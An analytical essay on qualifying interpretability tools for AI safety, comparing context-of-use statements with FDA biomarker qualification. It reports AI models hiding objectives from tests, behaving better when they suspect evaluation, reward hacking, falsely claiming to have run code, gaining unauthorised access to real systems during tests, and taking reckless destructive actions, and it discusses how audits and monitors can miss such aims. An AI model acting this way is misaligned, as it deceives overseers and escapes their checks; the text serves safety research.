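The table gives a draft statement for each use, with invented names and figures. The detector helps a company find users who want help with fraud. The steering edit is meant to stop a model from abandoning correct answers when a user objects. Both statements follow the nine-field template, with the required performance split into comparators and acceptance criteria.

| Field | Detector | Steering edit |
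|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Twenty features of dictionary D2 with a fixed threshold, added to linear probe P1 | One feature of dictionary D3, turned down by a fixed amount |
| Model and layer | Model M1, first release, layer 20 | Model M1, first release, layer 32 |
| Category of use | Detecting a known concept | Steering |
| Decision served | Which conversations a reviewer reads. The reviewer decides what to do about them. | Whether to release the edited model once it has passed the usual tests |
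| Population | Conversations in English and Spanish, of which about 1 in 10,000 seeks help with fraud | Factual questions in English where the user disputes M1's answer |
| Used alongside | A monitor that reads the text, and planted test cases | The usual release tests, and a switch that removes the edit |
| Comparators | P1 alone; a language model prompted to spot fraud | An instruction to stand by correct answers; fine-tuning on the same examples; a difference-in-means direction |
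| Acceptance criteria | On new data, flags at least 90% of fraud requests, including new kinds of jailbreak, and at most 1% of other conversations. For the same number of reviews, finds more fraud than either comparator. | At the strength used, M1 abandons correct answers less often than with any comparator. It accepts valid corrections as often as before, to within 2 percentage points, and loses at most 1 point on general tests. The effect lasts through long conversations and when users tell M1 to ignore its instructions. |
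| Excluded uses | Automatic blocking; treating an unflagged conversation as harmless; steering | Monitoring; explaining why M1 gives way; changing M1's behaviour during a pre-release audit |
| Events that end validity | A new version of M1, D2 or P1; a new language; a marked change in how common fraud is | A new version of M1 or D3; a different strength; new standing instructions |

To test what the detector misses, the company should plant realistic fraud requests among the conversations and count how many the detector flags. Random checks of unflagged conversations are unlikely to reveal the misses. In the earlier example, the detector missed 10 real cases among roughly 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding even one.

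For the steering edit, the criterion about valid corrections matters most, because a model that never changed its answers would abandon no correct ones but would also fail to correct its mistakes. The comparison with a prompt also needs enough conversations. If M1 abandons a correct answer in 10% of conversations with the best comparator and in 7% with the edit, 100 conversations under each are too few to distinguish the two rates. With 1,000 under each, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

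Each tool should also outperform its counterpart from a dictionary with random parts, but a feature can pass this easier test and still perform worse than a probe.

### If a simpler tool does better

Many dictionaries would fail against the comparators in these statements. Someone could object that the exercise is then pointless, since the company would do better with a probe or a prompt.

That conclusion is right for most known concepts. The FDA applies much the same rule to biomarkers, and its list of common faults includes failing to show that a biomarker improves on existing tests. A context-of-use statement describes a task, and a company can name whichever tool does it best. A probe needs the same evidence as a dictionary feature, including tests on new kinds of data. Probes' AxBench scores suggest that a tool that detects a concept well may still steer it poorly.

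A new tool doesn't have to outperform existing ones by itself if it improves results when used with them. The FDA qualified its 2018 kidney panel for use alongside the standard tests, so the panel only had to add something to them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionaries the same way, by comparing a full set of methods with and without them. Dictionaries failed this more lenient test too, because adding them did not improve results on average across the tasks. The draft detector combines a dictionary with a probe so that the company can find out whether its own case is an exception.

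The dictionary is rarely the cheaper option either. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating one labelled text at less than $0.00006, so 144 cost under a cent. Generated texts may not resemble real conversations, but anyone who can describe the concept can start with them cheaply.

The best argument for using dictionaries in this kind of work is that they help people find faults in the labelled examples. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so they removed this and similar clues before training any probes. The linear probe outperformed the dictionary, but its near-perfect score depended partly on data that the dictionary had helped to clean.

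Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature repeatedly disagreed with the labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. But the researchers later found that they could also identify the mislabelled sentences using an ordinary probe. A company that wants a dictionary for checking its data should therefore first try reading the examples on which a simple probe disagrees with the labels.

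## What evidence would an audit or a safety case need?

A company can count the mistakes of a detector or a steering edit. An audit covers the whole model, and its most important conclusions are often negative, such as that the model has no hidden aim. Reading a sample of conversations can't establish this, because a model with a hidden aim might behave well in all of them. The more the audit's conclusion depends on an interpretability tool, the more evidence the tool needs.

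### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from older safety-critical industries to AI. It specifies that the argument concerns deployment "in a given context", so a safety case has a context of use too.

Anthropic has published documents with this structure since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by its models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it:

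- experience with Anthropic's earlier models
- experience with adversarially designed training processes
- an examination of how the company trained these particular models
- the alignment assessment, in which the company tests how a model behaves and what it seems to be aiming for

Other claims cover what happens if this one is wrong, such as whether safeguards would limit the harm.

Interpretability evidence appears at a lower level of the argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's pre-release tests, puts its study of the model's internals in a section on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. The internal evidence therefore supports the alignment assessment, which is one of four supports for one of eight claims. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also lists exploratory interpretability as one of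 several supports.

### When the conclusion depends on the tool

Suppose a company will release a model only if the probability that it has a dangerous hidden aim is below 0.5% (an invented figure). Let *π* be that probability given all the other evidence. Let *β* be the tool's miss rate, the probability that it finds nothing when there is an aim to find. Assume for simplicity that the tool never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim becomes

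$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)}$$

The table shows the result for two values of *π*.

| Probability before using the tool | Tool misses 6% of aims | Tool misses half | Tool misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 5% |

In the first row, the company could release the model even if the tool were worthless. This is adjunctive use, like that of the FDA's kidney panel. In the second row, the decision depends on the tool's result, because the company can release the model only if the tool's miss rate is below about 9.5%. That limit applies to the miss rate for the kinds of aim this model might really have, which is much harder to measure than the miss rate on a set of test cases.

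A reviewer can find out which row applies by deleting the interpretability result from the safety case and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

This check can mislead if the other lines of evidence share a weakness. Suppose the 0.4% comes from red-teaming, staged temptations and thousands of simulated conversations. If the model recognises all of these as tests, it could behave well in them for that reason, and the true figure might be closer to 5%. The safety case would then depend on the interpretability result, even though it lists that result as only one of many lines of evidence. The reviewer should therefore repeat the check while assuming that the model recognises tests.

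A positive finding from a dictionary needs much less support than a negative one, because the red team can check it by trying to trigger the behaviour. A negative finding gives the red team nothing to follow up, so the company has to know how often the dictionary misses behaviour that is present.

### Can behavioural tests show that something is absent?

In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't support some of the claims that governments now want companies to make. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They think these presume evidence that models have no hidden objectives, or won't escape human control, while regulators mostly accept evidence from documents and behavioural tests. They read only four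 in the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest, so their account of individual laws needs checking.

The central argument doesn't depend on those details. If a model hides an objective whenever someone tests it, it will produce the same test results as a model without the objective, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for other claims, for example that a model has a certain capability or that its bias is within a stated limit.

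They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or when the evidence isn't of a kind that could support the claim.

The argument is right about a model that hides its objective every time. But many misaligned models would presumably misbehave in at least one of thousands of varied tests, so good behaviour in all of them still lowers *π*. It can't bring *π* close to zero if a model that always hides its objective is a serious possibility.

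Others have argued that interpretability can fill the gap. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) presents it as a source of the causal evidence that outside overseers need. Seth and Sankarapu are more cautious. They think interpretability is necessary for claims of absence but too immature to support them alone, and they propose a pilot in which a company supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

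- **A linear probe** that predicts from the model's activations whether the property in question is in play, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new cases of concealment.
- **Activation patching**, in which researchers change or disable components of the model to find those that the behaviour depends on. The effect must be at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- **A comparison before and after safety training**, to show that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during that training.

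An independent verifier would set the minimum thresholds in advance, rerun the company's code inside a secure computing environment, and publish the result even if the evidence failed to meet them. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models. None of the three needs a sparse dictionary, and they cite the studies in which dictionaries did worse than probes.

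The strongest reply, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge, is that the pilot could replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. A probe can pass every retest, and disabling a component can have exactly the predicted effect, even if neither has anything to do with a hidden aim. People might then trust the conclusion more because it seems to come with a causal explanation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that three independent lines of evidence are less likely to mislead than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask companies for narrower claims.

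Their answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test prompts. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. Three lines of evidence might well agree about refusal. But a verifier can't use test prompts to check the claim that a model has no hidden objective, so that claim falls outside the pilot, although it was the main reason for proposing a pilot.

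### An audit with a known answer

Testing whether auditors can find hidden aims requires a model that has one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model organism for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models are often trained with rewards from a second model that scores their answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed errors in such scoring models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general aim to do whatever it believed would score well.

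Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu summarise the game as a win for teams with interpretability tools over a team without access to the data. But the losing team had neither the tools nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. To measure what the dictionaries contributed, researchers would have to give some teams the weights and the data but no dictionary. The successful teams could also check leads from a feature against the training data or the model's replies.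 The game is therefore better evidence for using a dictionary to generate leads during an audit than for trusting a null result from one.

The game also involved only one flawed model. Three successes out of three are consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%, and that bound applies only to other teams looking for this particular objective. Because no team investigated a model without a hidden objective, the game did not measure false alarms.

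### Fifty out of fifty

Suppose researchers build 50 model organisms and a tool finds the flaw in every one. If the tool's true miss rate is *β* and each organism is an independent test, the probability of 50 successes is (1 − *β*)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-\beta)^{50} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

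A perfect score on 50 organisms can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of organisms gives almost the same answer. If the tool had missed two of the 50, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 12%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, researchers would need 299 successes in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the organisms are independent, which they may not be. If researchers made the 50 organisms with five training recipes, ten per recipe, the tool might either succeed or fail on all ten organisms from the same recipe. In the worst case there are only five independent tests, and the bound rises to about 45%.

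The bound applies only to flaws like those the researchers trained in. If the 50 organisms all flatter users or exploit scoring errors, the 6% bound does not apply to a model that acts to avoid being retrained.

### From model organisms to real models

The hardest gap in validation against outcomes is the shortage of known real cases. Kidney researchers could at least study people injured by a drug, but interpretability researchers know of few, if any, models that developed a hidden misaligned aim by accident, so they have to rely on tests with model organisms.

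Such tests are worth taking seriously partly because the model in Anthropic's game acquired its aim from documents and rewards, which ordinary training also uses. A model may therefore acquire a similar aim without anyone intending it. Anthropic reports signs that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes acts as if a hidden grader were checking its work. A tool that fails these tests will probably also fail to find unintended aims. If it can't find an aim that researchers deliberately trained in and can describe in a sentence, few people would trust it to find a subtler one.

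Successes on model organisms are harder to carry over to real models. Training a model on one narrow flaw may leave a concentrated trace, whereas an aim that forms gradually over the whole of training might be spread across many features. An aim could also survive because the company penalised only the signs of it that were visible during training, leaving the part that its tests and tools didn't detect. Auditors can usually guess that a model organism has a flaw, so they keep looking, but with a real model they have to decide when to stop without knowing whether it has one.

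Researchers can make the tests more convincing by having one group build the model organisms and another audit them, including models with no flaw, and holding back entire training recipes until the tool is final. A tool that finds aims produced by many unrelated recipes would deserve more trust than one that finds 50 aims produced by the same recipe, just as bone density is a better surrogate because it has been tested across different kinds of drug. These steps still don't show whether the tool would find an aim that nobody has thought of.

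Researchers could also check whether a tool's readings distinguish real incidents from harmless sessions. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Even if a tool flagged all four incidents, its miss rate could still be as high as 53%, and breaking into a system during a test isn't the same as having a hidden aim.

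### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic already uses evidence from the internals of models whose aims it doesn't know, mainly to question its own behavioural tests. In an early example, it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model's system card describes the effect in honeypots, which are staged temptations to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Suppressing test awareness had a modest effect this time. The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while other results changed little, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

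Anthropic gives two interpretations. One is that the model may be more likely to help with real misuse than the tests suggest. The other is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. In that case, a real criminal's request would trigger the same suspicion, and suppressing it removed a working safeguard. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which interpretation is right. One way would be to compare the model's readings on staged misuse with those on real attempts from past conversations.

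The suppression may also have been incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but, at least under some conditions, did little to reduce its unspoken awareness. If so, misbehaviour might have risen more had the model not suspected a test at all.

Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning but released the model in April 2026.

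The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used sparse dictionaries for a different purpose. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the model's card, an automated system monitored samples from the model's later training using features for concepts such as deception, test awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). This use detects known concepts, so it needs the same evidence as any other detector. It can't rule out an aim for which nobody chose a feature.

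In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. The behaviour had already established the problem, and the internal evidence helped explain it by making an innocent mistake less likely.

### What the latest cards conclude

The more recent cards rely on another tool, the natural language autoencoder, which takes the activations at one word and describes them in ordinary language. For Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. People then reviewed the patterns the investigator found.

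One of them is easy to check. A user asked the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model couldn't run code, but it wrote that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. The descriptions indicated that the model knew it had never run anything. The transcript confirms that there were no runs, so the descriptions were right about that, and they also suggest that the model probably wasn't just confused.

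Another case is much harder to check. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, the model gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, yet the descriptions presented the conversation as an exercise that someone would grade. Much later, the model's written reasoning included a brief mention of the possibility that the scenario was a role-play. This partly confirms that the model had suspicions, but not that they caused its good behaviour.

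Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated "significant misalignment concerns". That conclusion is reasonable for the patterns themselves, but it would only weakly support a claim that the released model has no hidden aim. All the activations came from an early version of the model, and the investigator read only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. This sample would probably have missed a hidden aim that never produced suspicious behaviour.

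In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributes this to the incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the rating changed because of behaviour rather than internal evidence. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

The latest card, from November 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its investigators scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 on 36%, and Mythos 5.1 on 35%. The risk rating remained "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

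The 43% doesn't show whether the model's suspicions make it behave better or worse, which is cheema's (2026) main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In some of the patterns in Mythos 5.1, the model took an unauthorised action because it thought the environment was fake, so it might behave better in real use than in the test.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding environment that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment. But the experiment measures what the 43% figure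 doesn't cover, and it didn't need access to the model's internals.

### Two draft statements

The table gives two context-of-use statements for the same dictionary, one adjunctive and one load-bearing, with invented names and figures. The load-bearing statement uses the example in which the other evidence leaves a 5% probability of a hidden aim.

| Field | Adjunctive | Load-bearing |
|---|---|---|
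| Tool and version | Dictionary D5 and a written procedure for the auditors who use it | The same |
| Model and layer | Model M1, release candidate, layers 10, 20 and 30 | Model M1, the exact version for release, same layers |
| Category of use | Supporting an audit | Supporting a safety case |
| Decision served | What the red team investigates next, and whether to delay release while it does so | Whether to release M1. If the auditors find no hidden aim, the safety case counts this as evidence that there is none. |
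| Population | Transcripts from pre-release tests, plus a random sample from internal use | Every kind of hidden aim that could lead M1 to cause serious harm |
| Used alongside | Red-teaming, a review of the training data, and monitoring after release. The safety case must reach the same conclusion without D5, even if M1 recognises tests. | The same checks, which leave a probability of 5% |
| Performance required | In the same number of hours, auditors with D5 confirm more problems than auditors without it | A miss rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, counting each training recipe once and using only recipes that D5's developers never saw; a known false-alarm rate on models without a flaw; the same verdict from a second team |
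| Excluded uses | Treating a clean result as reassurance | Other models; a release for which the other checks leave a probability above 5% |
| Events that end validity | A new version of M1 or D5 | Any further training of M1; a new version of D5; the discovery of a real hidden aim that the procedure missed |

Current evidence comes close to supporting the adjunctive statement. In the auditing game, teams that could use dictionaries found an aim they hadn't known about, and dictionaries have produced leads that experiments later confirmed. Nobody has published the comparison the statement requires, between auditors with a dictionary and otherwise equally equipped auditors without one. A company could run this comparison on a few model organisms. Until it has the results, it could use D5 provisionally, since a false lead takes up some of the red team's time and a clean result changes nothing.

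No current evidence could support the statement that a safety case would depend on. To show a miss rate below 9.5%, the procedure would have to find the hidden aim in 30 out of 30 unrelated training recipes, and the published game used only one recipe. Even 30 successes wouldn't cover "every kind of hidden aim", because all 30 would be kinds that someone had thought to build.

The company could, for example, limit the context-of-use statement to aims that a model might learn from flaws in its scoring. Researchers could then test the statement on model organisms with such aims, and a good result would support that part of the safety case. For any other aim, the company would have to rely on other evidence, or on safeguards that limit the harm whatever the model's aim.

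## Who could qualify interpretability tools, and could they keep pace with new models?

A company with good evidence for a context-of-use statement would still need someone to judge that evidence, preferably before a new model replaces the one the statement describes. The FDA has judged biomarkers in this way since 2007, and its reviews have rarely been quick.

### Eleven biomarkers since 2007

*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) used the FDA's public database of qualification projects to show that the agency had accepted 61 biomarker projects by July 2025 and qualified eight of them. Thirty were still at the first stage, the Letter of Intent. All eight qualified biomarkers went through the FDA's older procedure, and the most recent was qualified in 2018. According to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*,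 the FDA then qualified three more in the last two months of 2025: a blood enzyme that indicates liver injury, AIM-NASH (after more than five years) and bone density.

The table compares review times, in months, with the targets in the FDA's guidance of November 2020.

| Step | Target | Median, all projects | Median since the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the Letter of Intent | 3 | 6 | 13.4 |
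| Group prepares the Qualification Plan | None | 32 | Not reported |
| FDA reviews the Qualification Plan | 6 | 14 | 11.9 |
| FDA reviews the Full Qualification Package | 10 | Not reported | Not reported |

Sources disagree about the target time for reviewing a plan. Collins and colleagues describe 14 months as seven months late, which implies a target of seven months. *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, a summary from their organisation, Friends of Cancer Research, gives six months in one place and seven in another. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* and Pink Sheet both give six, so the typical plan was probably eight months late. The seven-month figure may date from an earlier stage, when an FDA official proposed a range of six to eight months, as Pink Sheet reported at the time.

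The FDA's targets also apply only to complete submissions. The ten months for the final package start when the agency declares it reviewable, according to Bioprocess Online's (2020) description of the draft guidance. Collins and colleagues counted from the day of submission, so part of the excess may be time that the FDA doesn't count.

However one counts the time, a group that matched these medians would need more than four years before it could submit its final package. This is only a rough estimate, because it adds medians from different and rather small sets of projects. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026.

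### Why it takes so long

A lack of money and staff explains part of the delay. Drug companies pay fees that fund the review of their applications, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. Biomarker qualification has no such funding and no deadlines in law. FDA representatives said at a meeting in December 2025 that reviews are delayed when staff shortages make specialists from other divisions unavailable.

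The next fee agreement, for 2028 to 2032, may not help much. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the FDA would build lessons from biomarker qualification into its routine reviews. But the long list of dated commitments in Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) includes no review deadlines for qualification. The proposal is due to reach Congress by 15 January 2027.

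The incentives are also weak. Whoever qualifies a biomarker pays for the evidence, and competitors can then use the result. Michael Montalto, who helped take AIM-NASH through the process, told a meeting reported by Pink Sheet that drug companies "aren't in the business of developing drug development tools". Toolmakers are, but they can't be sure anyone will still want their tool after five years. They also have to disclose information about it, which Tala Fakhouri, formerly of the FDA's drug centre, said academics and small technology companies don't want to do when the tool is proprietary. Early versions of the 2016 law included a confidential route, which industry preferred, but the FDA opposed it because the agency lacked the resources.

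Finally, a group gets no formal recognition until the FDA makes its only decision, at the end. Lauren Oliva of the drug company Biogen compared this to putting all one's eggs in one basket, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*.

Some of the delay is the time the science takes. Groups working on surrogate endpoints took a median of 47 months to prepare a plan, compared with 31 for other projects, according to AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform*. The bone density project would have had to pool 52 trials even if the FDA had been faster. Many of the groups with projects still at the first stage are probably preparing their plans and have not given up.

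### Four tiers instead of one decision

In *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a working group convened by the advocacy organisation Friends of Cancer Research proposed replacing the single decision with four levels of recognition. The last column below adds rough counterparts for interpretability, which are not part of the proposal.

| Tier | What the evidence shows | What people could use it for | Interpretability counterpart |
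|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The assay measures reliably and accurately | Collecting data in trials | Labels hold on new texts, results repeat, and the dictionary beats one with random parts |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The biomarker is biologically plausible, with some early clinical support | Exploratory analysis and new hypotheses | Suggesting hypotheses |
| 3. Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome | Lower-risk uses in many drug programmes, or a higher-risk use in one | Detection or steering in one product |
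| 4. Full qualification | Strong analytical and clinical evidence for the stated use | Higher-risk uses in any programme | Supporting a safety case |

A group could enter at whichever tier its evidence supported, and stay there. If the FDA had already relied on a biomarker in a decision about one drug, that would count towards tier 3. Congress would have to change section 507 before the FDA could adopt the tiers, because the law defines qualification as a single decision on a complete package.

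The first tier validates the measuring tool separately because several tools can measure the same biomarker, and the people who build tools can rarely run clinical studies. At present, a group has to supply evidence for both the tool and the biomarker's clinical validity, which Fakhouri complains people "always conflate". If the FDA recognised a method once, each company would only have to show that the biomarker was clinically valid for its own disease. Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech adds that a toolmaker could contribute its part and let someone else build on it.

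This would save much repeated work, but laboratories can't validate a tool for every purpose at once. When C-Path and FNIH wanted to use nearly the same kidney biomarkers for individuals instead of groups, the FDA questioned the laboratory data again. A tier 1 decision would therefore be more useful if the measured errors were published with it, so later users could judge whether they were small enough for their purposes. The working group also included people from C-Path, FNIH, PathAI and several drug companies, who would benefit from an easier process.

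Tier 1 has an extra risk for sparse dictionaries, because a reader might take a certificate for a "deception" feature as approval to use it to catch deceptive models. The certificate would have to state that nobody had yet tested the feature against the model's behavior.

### Bridging studies and change plans

Laboratories often replace an assay after researchers have collected years of evidence with the old one. They then run a bridging study, which measures the same samples with both assays. If the results agree closely enough, the earlier evidence can still be used.

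Friends of Cancer Research gives the example of a laboratory switching from PCR, which copies and detects chosen stretches of DNA, to newer methods that sequence many fragments at once. The laboratory may have to repeat the analytical validation, but the link between the biomarker and the disease can still hold because the new method doesn't change the patient's biology.

A predetermined change control plan goes further by having a medical device company list beforehand the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result it needs. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Friends of Cancer Research wants something similar for biomarkers, so that a group could say in advance how it expects to widen a context of use and what evidence each step would require.

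An AI company could attach such a plan to the last field of its context-of-use statement, which lists the events that end validity. For example, if the company trained its model further, it would test the fraud detector from the earlier draft statement by running the same 400 planted fraud requests through the old and new versions of the model. The plan would allow the detection rate to fall by at most 5 percentage points. These figures are invented.

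The detector catches 360 requests in the old version and 352 in the new one, a fall of 2 points. The uncertainty depends on the requests where the two versions differ. Write *b* for the number caught only in the old version, *c* for the number caught only in the new one, and *n* for the total. The standard error of the fall is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

If *b* is 20 and *c* is 12, this is about 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a fall of 4.8, so the detector passes. With only 100 requests and the same proportions, the interval would extend to a fall of about 7.5 points, and the detector would fail.

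The company should also compare each version with the original standard, not only with the previous version. A detector that loses 2 points at each of five releases would pass every comparison with its predecessor and still end up 10 points worse.

### What carries over

A new dictionary for an existing model is like the PCR example, in which the assay changed and the patients stayed the same. A new model is more like a new species of patient, because the link between a feature and the model's behaviour may have changed along with the feature. The table shows which evidence could remain valid after each kind of change.

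| Evidence | New version of the model | Retrained dictionary | Neurons in place of a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the behaviour, and pass marks | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Test conversations | Keep the prompts, but collect and label new replies | Keep | Keep |
| Reconstruction error and labels | Redo | Redo | No reconstruction needed; describe the neurons afresh |
| Detection and steering results | Redo | Redo | Redo |
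| Results for probes and prompts | Redo | Keep | Keep |
| Findings confirmed without the tool | Treat as hypotheses | Keep | Keep |
| Model organisms | Build new ones from the new model | Reuse, with auditors who don't know the flaws | Reuse, with auditors who don't know the flaws |

Redoing the tests can mean a short bridging study if the company has only trained the model a little further. If it has trained a new model from scratch, it has to start again, since the old dictionary may not accept the new model's activations if their length is different. Until the tests are finished, the company could still use the tool to suggest hypotheses.

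A retrained dictionary needs new tests even when the model hasn't changed, because Bal found that retraining with the same settings changed which features worked. But the company can reuse its fraud requests and its test results for the comparator probe, and producing those may have taken most of the effort.

Bridging is weakest when the tool is used to support a safety case. A new model may be able to hide an aim in ways that its predecessor couldn't, and tests carried over from the predecessor wouldn't cover them. For this use, a change plan can only commit the company to repeating the whole audit.

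### If the field moves to neurons

Researchers may soon face the situation in the last column of the table. Cammarata, at Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that neurons are worth studying directly. A follow-up technical paper from colleagues there, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

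Some of that evidence may not carry over from one model to another. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that all the sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from one model. In that model, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation short enough to read in a small model might therefore be far too long in a large one.

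Anthropic's work on neurons is more useful here because it tests them one use at a time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results give a company little reason to replace a validated probe with neurons, but they do justify a bridging study if the company steers with a dictionary.

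The audit result is harder to extend. Some of the methods compare each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the model it came from. This comparison works when the flaw appeared during fine-tuning and the auditor has a clean original. A company worried about an aim that formed gradually throughout training may have no clean original.

One practical advantage of neurons for a qualification scheme is that nobody trains them separately from the model, so there is no dictionary version to track. Shone and Dunlap also find that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If that holds widely, a neuron's description might often remain accurate after a minor update, and a bridging study could check this with little effort.

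Old descriptions of neurons would still need checking. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. According to Shone and Dunlap, the neuron's existing automated description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John. Someone who wanted to steer the model with this neuron would learn little from that description.

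### Who would decide?

The FDA can qualify a biomarker for every company because human bodies are much alike, but a dictionary trained on one company's model is useless on another's. A common scheme could therefore qualify only a procedure: how to train the dictionary, which tests to run and what results to require. Someone would then have to check each use of the procedure on a particular model, and this could be a different organization from the one that qualified the procedure.

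Researchers could start at once by stating a tool's context of use in each paper. This takes almost no effort and automatically keeps pace with research. It is probably enough for tools that only suggest hypotheses, but it isn't qualification, because nobody independent checks the evidence.

Developers have the models, the activations and the staff to repeat tests at every release. It is hard to see who else would test a low-risk detector used inside one product. But developers want to release their models, so their own verdict on a tool carries little weight when a release depends on it. In drug development, companies also usually produce the evidence, but the FDA makes the decision.

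Embedded assessors, who work inside a company but for another organisation, are the newest candidates. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

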